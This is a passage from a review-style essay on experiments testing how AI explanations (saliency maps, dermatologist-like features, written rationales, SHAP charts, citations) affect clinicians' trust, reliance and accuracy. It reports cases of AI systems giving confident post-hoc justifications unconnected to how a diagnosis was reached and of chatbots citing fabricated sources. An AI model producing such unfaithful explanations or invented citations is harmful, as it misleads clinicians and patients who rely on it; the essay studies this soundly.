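Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, did test dermatologists, and got a more encouraging result with a different kind of explanation. They started from a weakness of saliency maps that they call the interpretability gap. A map shows where in the image the model found something, but not what it found. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist who sees a suspicious feature there may assume that the model used it and take the map as support for her own judgement, even though the model may have picked up on a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

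To close this gap, the researchers built a model that looks for the features dermatologists use. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified skin images, marking the features that justified each diagnosis, and the model learned to detect them. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these features. Its explanation names the features and outlines where it found each one.

The study's 2023 preprint describes a three-phase test in which 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with the model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses were significantly higher with explanations than with predictions alone.

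Xu and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their own finding that the type of explanation did not significantly affect diagnostic performance. If dermatologists trust a system more but are no more accurate with it, the extra trust hasn't yet helped patients. It might still help them later, if it persuades reluctant doctors to use a system that works.

The follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, noted that participants may rate their trust to meet the researchers' expectations, so they set out to observe behaviour instead. In their study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions, then again with explanations added, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes.

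Balanced accuracy, here the average of the shares of melanomas and moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013, Cohen's d = 0.29). This small effect amounts to roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists, each assessing 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In the smaller group that used the dedicated device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, according to the study's 2024 preprint. Dermatologists with more experience gained as much as the others.

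Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. That fits with dermatologists looking again when the advice surprised them, instead of simply accepting it or ignoring it. However, the extra looking could also be a sign of confusion.

A weakness of this design is that the dermatologists had always seen each image once before they saw the explanations, so some of the gain might come from a second look. The experiment by Xu and colleagues offers a rough check, because its AI-first participants also judged each image twice but received no new information the second time. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 points for physicians, and neither change was significant, so a second look may have little effect. But those participants reconsidered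 straight away and weren't dermatologists, and the physicians' 2.3-point rise is nearly as large as the 2.8 points that Chanda and colleagues attribute to explanations.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 2024 study measured trust and confidence, and Xu and colleagues also found that written explanations raised physicians' confidence. On accuracy, the confidence interval for the physicians' results is wide enough to include a gain of 2.8 points from explanations. The eye-tracking study could detect such a small effect because it compared each dermatologist with herself. Xu and colleagues compared different physicians with one another, which avoids the problem of a second look but requires many more participants.

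If there is a real difference, a likely cause is how the explanations were produced. GPT-4V received a finished diagnosis and had to justify it, so its reasons had no connection to how the classifier reached the answer. Sound and unsound arguments would both appear as confident bullet points. In the model by Chanda and colleagues, the diagnosis depends on the listed features, and the display outlines each one on the image. A dermatologist who doesn't find the feature in the outlined area learns that part of the basis for the diagnosis is missing. The display is therefore partly a verification interface, though the evidence for each claim is part of the patient's image instead of a passage of text.

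The outline is useful only to someone who can recognise the feature, which dermatologists spend years learning to do. It might persuade a generalist, or a lay person using the ABCDE rule, without helping them check the diagnosis. The tasks also differed, since telling melanomas from moles on magnified images is much narrower than naming any skin disease from an ordinary photograph.

These studies can't separate the effect of the type of explanation from that of the reader's expertise, because they changed both at once. A better test would randomly assign dermatologists to one type of explanation or the other and include enough wrong diagnoses to count how many they accept. That count is needed because over-reliance can rise even when average accuracy improves. Chanda and colleagues studied false reliance in 2026.

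## X-rays and ultrasound: text, highlighted regions and comparison images

Researchers who study medical images have mostly tested visual explanations (heatmaps, boxes around the suspicious area, or example images to compare with the patient's). The evidence on written explanations in radiology therefore rests largely on one chest X-ray experiment, which comes close to the test that the skin studies lacked. The same clinicians saw written explanations, saliency maps, both together and neither, and the AI was wrong often enough to measure how many of its errors they accepted.

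### Text against saliency maps

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from Britain and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. For every X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

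A single image classifier made every prediction, although participants believed they were working with four different AI models. Only the display changed, in random order. The saliency maps came from the classifier. The text came from a language component that was trained on real radiology reports and received the image and the predicted finding. This component was far less capable than today's language models, but its text sounded like a radiologist's.

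Three experienced radiologists judged whether each prediction was right and rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct information its explanation contained. An AI can correctly identify pneumonia but describe it in the wrong part of the lung, or wrongly report bleeding in the lung and support that with an accurate description of a shadow that has another cause. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of the ratings, which gave four combinations of right or wrong predictions with higher- or lower-rated explanations.

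| AI's advice | Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Better half | Participants who said the finding was present were most often "definite" about it |
| Right | Worse half | With text, participants were 6.6 points more accurate than with a saliency map and 5.7 points more accurate than with both |
| Wrong | Better half | With text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the advice than with no explanation |
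| Wrong | Worse half | Participants who rejected the advice found poor saliency maps more useful than good ones; poor text gave no such help |

Averaged over all cases, the four displays led to about the same accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants who read text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a saliency map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. With text, participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of all cases, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

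Text explanations made readers agree with the AI more often, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. At 70% accuracy, the two effects roughly cancelled out. With a more accurate AI, text would probably have helped more than it hurt, even if readers were no better at spotting the AI's errors.

Participants also gave too little weight to the quality of the text explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants who read text explanations did better than the others because they followed the advice anyway. Participants paid more attention to the quality of saliency maps, which could also mislead them. When a good map accompanied wrong advice, or a poor map accompanied right advice, they were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation.

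Showing text and a saliency map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a map alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues also give the first difference as 4.3 points, for what seems to be the same comparison. Using a statistical model, they estimate accuracy with text alone at 76.5% in these cases, which implies about 84% with both. One possible reason is that each can expose a fault in the other. For example, even a student could notice the mismatch if the text described fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlighted the right shoulder.

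But a hospital can't ensure that good explanations appear only beside good advice. In the mismatched cases, performance was 3.9 points lower with both shown than with neither (p = 0.06). All of these figures are estimates from a statistical model, and some of the differences are no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Kayser and colleagues single out the benefit of the combination in matched cases as remaining significant. I would therefore treat the over-reliance on text as moderately well supported but not settled.

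On average, participants ranked text explanations first, just ahead of text combined with a saliency map, and ranked the saliency map alone last, below no explanation. They guessed that the AI with saliency maps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Decisions took 43 seconds with text, compared with 36 with no explanation. Participants spent no longer on explanations that contained errors, which suggests that they often didn't notice the errors.

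### Comparing the patient's X-ray with confirmed examples

To check a written explanation against an X-ray, a doctor has to remember what the disease looks like. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to help by showing her confirmed examples. If the AI diagnoses a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the doctor sees the patient's X-ray beside four others in which physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax. She compares them, chooses a diagnosis from 14 options and rates her confidence from 1 to 10.

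The two "factors" are the software's retrieval of correct examples and the doctor's judgement that the patient's X-ray matches them. The software picks examples by their diagnosis rather than their resemblance to the patient's X-ray (unlike the similar images in the dermatology experiment), so a wrong diagnosis should be easier to notice.

Sixty-nine American physicians took part, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 X-rays, three with each of four displays, and the AI was right for two-thirds of the X-rays. None of the displays had a written explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether checking works better than reading one. The last column below combines the two before it, weighted two to one.

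| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with the four examples, but it is the accuracy for cases where the AI was right. Most of the improvement came from the AI's diagnosis. Adding the examples raised accuracy in these cases by a further 5 points, or about seven answers out of roughly 138. Solomon and colleagues report no test of whether this gain could be due to chance, and with so few answers it easily could be.

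When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate with each display as they were without AI. Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise. But physicians without AI got only 24% of these X-rays right, so, as in the dermatology experiment, there were few correct answers that bad advice could have changed. The paper doesn't report how often physicians chose the AI's wrong answer, which would show whether this conclusion is right.

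Doctors who weren't sure of their answer were reportedly right about 30% of the time with the four examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a saliency map. However, doctors rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have changed who counted as unsure. Each of these groups was also probably small.

Another experiment, published in the journal Radiology in 2024, found an advantage for highlighted regions over comparison images. It involved 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some physicians saw only "local" explanations, which give the reason for a particular prediction, here by drawing a box around the abnormal area. The others saw only "global" explanations, which convey how the system works in general, here by showing a typical example of the diagnosis and stating that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it. Each physician reviewed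 eight cases, and the AI's advice was wrong on two of them.

When the AI's advice was correct, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly if they saw a box marking a region of the image and 85.3% if they saw an example image. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The box helped most when the abnormality was easy to miss. It raised accuracy from 46% to 64% for a broken rib, but made no difference for a collapsed lung that 97% of physicians identified either way. The box may have helped largely by showing physicians where to look.

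This experiment also shows much more clearly how strongly advice affects physicians, because the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong for the same eight X-rays. The gap of 60 to 70 points therefore can't be due to harder cases. Part of it presumably reflects help from right advice rather than harm from wrong advice, but nobody read the X-rays without AI, so the two can't be separated. Still, when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians also gave the wrong diagnosis about three times in four, on X-rays that most of them got right with good advice.

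Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Fast agreement is an imperfect measure of simple trust, since a box around a broken rib also makes the break quicker to verify, but it is more worrying when the advice is wrong. Physicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, so a survey alone would not have shown the change in their behaviour.

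The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Solomon and colleagues used four example images and heatmaps from a real model. In the larger experiment, physicians saw only one example image, and three radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good AI. A precise box is easier to use than a blurry heatmap, but four examples show more of how a disease can vary than one does.

### Estimating a baby's age from an ultrasound image

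A 2025 Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, also used comparison images, but participants estimated the age of a fetus instead of making a diagnosis. Sonographers usually work out fetal age by measuring the head and other structures. In this study, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar judged it by eye from 65 images of the fetal head, which they are not trained to do.

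The sonographers made their estimates in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps and boxes to show which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images of known age.

| Measure | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
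| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate clearly helped. Adding the explanation improved accuracy by a further 1.4 days, but this was not significant (p = 0.6). Trust and reliance did not change significantly either. Confidence did rise significantly, but only by a very small amount. Nicolson and colleagues point out that some participants may have felt more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. This repetition could also explain the small improvement in accuracy.

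Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The analysis also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. The study does, however, rule out the idea that explanations reliably produce a large increase in trust.

Nicolson and colleagues had to define appropriate reliance without a clear line between right and wrong advice. They counted reliance as appropriate if participants moved towards the AI's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not move towards it otherwise. This definition is sensible but generous, because a sonographer whose first estimate is off by 30 days counts as relying appropriately on a perfect AI estimate even if she moves only one day towards it.

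The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Even with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. One participant reasonably felt that it was enough explanation if the algorithm "has been proven to be accurate".

The effect of explanations also varied widely around the averages. Six participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of those who improved said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust. Another participant found that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", stopped looking at its predictions, and became less accurate by 4.4 days. People who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who improved (a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change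 in error), but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who they would be.

Participants also became less comfortable with the idea of using such software at work, with their average rating falling from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it. Some found the matches baffling because the boxes covered a different part of the skull from the one in the test image. An explanation can lower trust in a model that is more accurate than its user, which would be undesirable here.

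According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, no experiment has yet tested how sonographers handle deliberately wrong suggestions while they are scanning.

### Can a heatmap expose a bad model?

In theory, a saliency map is most valuable when a model has learned the wrong thing. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and the map highlights the patient's bones, the doctor has good reason to ignore the diagnosis.

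Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the effect of AI explanations in a 2023 JAMA study. They randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports. The clinicians, who included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI to establish a baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

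The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for these models' predictions openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4% from the baseline with a standard model and explanations. It fell by 11.3% with a biased model, and explanations did not offset the fall.

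The screen showed a clue, but clinicians had to recognise it. Ribs lie in front of the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a patch of colour over bone may look much like one over lung. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can infer age from bone density has no reason to suspect that it is doing so.

A more recent mammography study had a much better result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI and heatmaps, leaving at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious the images were. When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and in 17.8% with one. When they decided first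 and saw the AI's recommendation afterwards, heatmaps reduced the rate at which they changed a correct answer to a wrong one from 33.9% to 17.2%.

This is the strongest evidence here that pictures can reduce over-reliance, but the way the researchers created the errors may have exaggerated the effect. They changed the recommendation, while the heatmap presumably still showed what the model had originally found. A radiologist could then see a worrying recommendation next to an unremarkable heatmap, or the reverse. When a real model makes a mistake, the same faulty process produces the heatmap, which may well match the wrong recommendation. The study also had only six readers, and the heatmap stage always came last.

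*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which saliency maps added little to the AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. The ultrasound study found a similar pattern, though the neurosurgeons were a larger group and their task was closer to their own field.

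A larger experiment found pictures more helpful. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding on 50 head CT scans.

 

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the final version of a study, which appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices each read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with a prediction whose evidence the AI had marked on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

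When the AI was right, annotated advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who would be right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so we can't tell from it how much the annotations added. Gaube and colleagues also report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding, and that participants found it more useful than the bare prediction. The annotated advice did not make them significantly faster.

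They also found that rejecting right advice did more damage overall than accepting wrong advice. This depends partly on the AI's accuracy. When an AI is right 80% of the time, clinicians have four chances to reject right advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. If they had behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could easily have been the bigger problem.

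## Where written explanations did help: clinical notes added to feature scores

The best evidence for written explanations comes from models that predict from a patient's records instead of an image. These models are usually explained with a SHAP chart, which shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. Most of the cardiovascular clinicians Haas and colleagues interviewed preferred this format, but one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". A few sentences explaining the chart in clinical terms might therefore help more than text about an X-ray, which the doctor can look at herself.

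### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula. Its main property is that the shares always add up to the prediction:

prediction = average prediction + share of input 1 + share of input 2 + share of input 3

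Suppose a model predicts how many units of red blood cells a patient will need during surgery. Its inputs are the patient's haemoglobin, the type of operation, and whether the patient takes a blood thinner. Its average prediction is 1 unit, but it predicts 5 for one patient.

SHAP finds haemoglobin's share by measuring how much the prediction rises when the patient's low haemoglobin is added. The rise depends on which inputs are already included, so SHAP averages it over all six possible orders of the three inputs.

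| Inputs already there | Prediction before | Prediction after | Rise | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blood thinner | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Operation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The average rise is (2×1 + 1×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / 6 = 1.5 units. With the same invented numbers, the operation's share is 2 units and the blood thinner's is 0.5, and 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.

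A clinical explanation of this chart might read: "This patient is anaemic, takes a blood thinner and is having an operation that often causes heavy bleeding." This is easier to understand than three bars on a chart, but neither shows whether the prediction is right. Even if the patient needs only 2 units, the shares will still add up to 5 and the sentence will sound sensible.

### The blood-ordering experiment

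Before many operations, doctors have to decide how much blood to have ready. According to *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk*, preparing matched blood can take hours or days, while a delay of minutes in the operating room can be life-threatening. But preparing blood for patients who are unlikely to need it is wasteful.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested explanations of AI advice on prescribing blood products before surgery. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had made such prescriptions. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and then decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Each clinician used all three forms, and the researchers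 varied the order.

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

(The first three rows are approximate averages across faculty doctors, fellows and residents, weighted by the size of each group.)

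This result supports written explanations much more strongly than anything in the skin or X-ray experiments. The clinicians were doing a task from their own work, and their ratings and decisions moved in the same direction. Among residents, the largest group, trust rose from 25.7 with the result alone to 31.0 with the full explanation (Cohen's d of about 1.25). The extra text didn't seem to burden the clinicians, who rated all three versions about equally low for unnecessary complexity.

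The written explanation accounts for only part of the effect, since the SHAP chart alone produced nearly half of the rise in weight of advice and more than half of the rise in trust. The experiment did not test the text without the chart, so it can't show how well the text would work alone. The two may well complement each other. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, five people with healthcare backgrounds tried a chat assistant and a dashboard that offered the same explanations, and all three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined them.

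The effect also differed between departments, which the averages don't show. Surgeons' trust scores rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the full explanation, about as much as everyone else's. But the weight they gave the advice when ordering blood rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). For emergency doctors, it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. Perhaps surgeons had firmer views about how much blood their own operations need.

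### Would clinicians have followed wrong advice too?

None of the four measures in the table depends on whether the advice was right, so the rise in weight of advice may not be an improvement.

Suppose a doctor first orders 2 units of blood and the AI recommends 6. With a weight of advice of 0.50, she ends at 4 units. If an explanation raises the weight to 0.73, she ends at about 4.9. That same weight of 0.73 cuts the shortfall from 2 units to about 1 if the patient needs 6 units, but raises the excess from 2 units to about 3 if the patient needs only 2.

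The clinicians were also relying heavily on the AI before they saw any explanation. Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022). On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice when nothing suggested that it was especially good or bad, and 48% when the adviser's description suggested high quality. The clinicians in the blood-ordering experiment moved about 50% of the way when they saw only the AI's result and 73% when they also saw the full explanation. Relying this heavily on the AI could be sensible if it was very accurate, but it leaves less room for clinicians' own judgement to correct an error.

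An earlier experiment also found that an explanation with a written summary increased the weight of advice. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and only five doctors, to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack. They deliberately used only patients whose heart attacks the AI had correctly predicted, so moving towards the AI's answer was always right and the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance. Their formula for the weight of advice also ignores the direction of a change, so someone who moved away from the advice would count as having followed it.

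An intensive care experiment did include bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. For each of six patients with sepsis, they chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a fictitious AI's recommendation, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were for dangerously high or low doses.

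Physicians said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.) Encouragingly, this shows that clinicians can recognise badly wrong advice. But the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses moved further after unsafe advice, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.01 after safe advice, presumably because the unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had first chosen. So a physician may refuse to let a machine give a dose and still shift her own prescription towards it.

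Physicians don't seem to have spotted the unsafe advice through the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed eye movements from 19 physicians in the simulated ward. Their eyes stopped on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the difference came from stops on the recommendation. Their eyes stopped on the explanations 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Because every recommendation came with explanations, the experiment can't show whether physicians would have prevented fewer unsafe doses without them.

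Obvious overdoses are probably easier to reject than plausible mistakes. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, which used an imaginary drug for a rare disease, the AI's wrong classifications influenced most physicians' doses, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

### Does the content of the explanation matter?

Another intensive care experiment suggests that a list of important inputs is not persuasive by itself. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 doctors written sepsis cases and compared their doses with those of doctors who had no advice. AI advice shifted fluid doses by 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated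 to how closely they followed the advice.

Several of those doctors said the inputs listed as important didn't seem physiologically plausible. A clinical note could answer that objection by pointing out a real connection the doctor had missed, or by making a spurious one sound reasonable. Kelly and colleagues found that charts of important inputs helped clinicians trust a mental health model when the charts mirrored clinical reasoning. But a model can be wrong for reasons that sound clinical, and a good writer, human or machine, can make almost any list of inputs sound clinical.

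Lukassen and colleagues found signs of this when they had language models turn SHAP values into prose explaining forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same language models then judged the forecasts in place of human readers. The prose did not make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks, but it raised their confidence, and a control condition suggested that this came from the presence of text rather than its content. When the inputs were unlike anything the forecasting model had been trained on, judges that read an explanation were worse at flagging the forecast as unreliable. Language models are poor substitutes for doctors, so this is weak evidence about clinicians, but it suggests that the blood-ordering experiment could use a note of the same length that adds no information as a control. If that note also raised the weight of advice to 0.73, clinicians would be responding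 to the presence of an explanation rather than to its reasons.

### More detail without more trust

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, tested whether trust keeps rising as explanations become more detailed. The 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, judged whether breast scans showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They assessed ten images without AI and ten at each of four levels of explanation. None of the explanations was in prose, so the experiment did not test the effect of writing.

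| Level | What the AI showed | Trust, compared with level 1 | Accuracy, compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnosis only | – | – |
| 2 | Adds the probability of each diagnosis | −0.05 | +0.5 points |
| 3 | Adds the estimated location of the tumour | +0.06 | −7.3 points |
| 4 | Adds high- and low-confidence areas for the tumour | −0.15 | −6.8 points |

Average trust at level 1 was about 3 on a five-point scale. None of the changes in trust was statistically significant, but the drops in accuracy at levels 3 and 4 were. Level 3 had the highest trust rating and the lowest accuracy of the four levels. Clinicians also found level 4 harder to understand than the diagnosis alone and took longer over it.

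However, everyone saw the levels in the same order, so the later drops might be due to tiredness, or to harder images if each level used a different set. The earlier finding that trust rose once clinicians had used the system is similarly uncertain. Rezaeian and colleagues compared ratings of particular AI suggestions with a rating of AI in oncology or radiology that clinicians had given beforehand, and people may answer those two questions differently.

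The results may have differed because the clinical explanation in the blood-ordering experiment helped readers interpret a chart already on the screen, while each new level in the breast cancer experiment gave them something else to interpret.

### What the reviews found

Explanations raise trust fairly often in the wider literature. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning raised trust by 17.5%. Such counts can overstate the benefit of explanations. The imaging review lists the neurosurgeons who read brain MRIs with saliency maps among its examples of better decisions, but most of their improvement came from the AI's prediction alone.

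Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies and found more mixed results. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, and complex or contradictory ones could lower it. This fits both the blood-ordering and the breast cancer results.

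Counting the five positive studies overstates the strength of the evidence. In the largest, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI results more explainable were also more inclined to trust them, but this is only a correlation. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, a finding that relies on people knowing why their trust changed. An experiment with 223 physicians, by contrast, found that marking the evidence on X-rays had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

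Among the studies with mixed results, a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists making chemotherapy decisions is especially relevant to over-reliance. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when given explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

The 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues covers 19 studies of explanations, although not all of them measured the same things.

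| Outcome | Better or higher | No effect | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and related attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance with the AI (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

A good explanation should lower clinicians' trust when the AI's advice is wrong, and this happened in two of the three studies where trust fell. Jackson and colleagues conclude that explanations often raised trust in effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

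Only two studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, while three found that explanations made wrong advice more damaging. One study found both, so its explanations seem to have made clinicians follow the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong.

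## Source citations: whether they support the answer and whether doctors open them

When a doctor uses an AI's explanation to judge its advice, she is relying on more of the AI's own output. A citation points her to an outside source, such as a guideline or a trial report, that she can read herself. How much this helps depends on whether the source supports the AI's answer and whether she opens it.

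In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on AI-generated health information, Peng and Feng (2026) ask whether a cited source is real, whether it supports the particular statement, and whether it is good enough for the particular reader and her decision. They argue that an ordinary reference list often shows only that the sources are real, and not always reliably.

Checking also gets harder with each step. Ashoo (2026), a physician, writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that following a link to the right passage is straightforward, but noticing that the AI overlooked a trial's exclusion criteria takes much longer. Deciding whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence for a particular patient can mean redoing the reasoning from scratch, in which case the AI has saved little work.

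### Do the cited sources exist?

In 2023, chatbots' citations often did not support their answers. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* found that 159 of the 162 articles cited by GPT-3.5 were fake (98%), as were 53 of the 257 cited by GPT-4 (21%).

Invented citations are now much rarer, at least in some products. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) found errors such as a wrong author or year in 3.0% of 7,676 chatbot citations to real studies, plus 23 citations that matched no publication. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that answers from retrieved medical literature, does better. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations it gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

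General-purpose chatbots can still be hard to check, even when they invent little. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. That doesn't mean ChatGPT-4o made up the other 28. Five were fabricated, and 21 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up. (DeepSeek did worse, with 13 fabricated citations out of 39.)

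Vague references are slow to trace. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to cite by author and year, and a PubMed search for one such reference, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 results. The researchers estimate that tracing a reference like this takes two to five minutes per claim.

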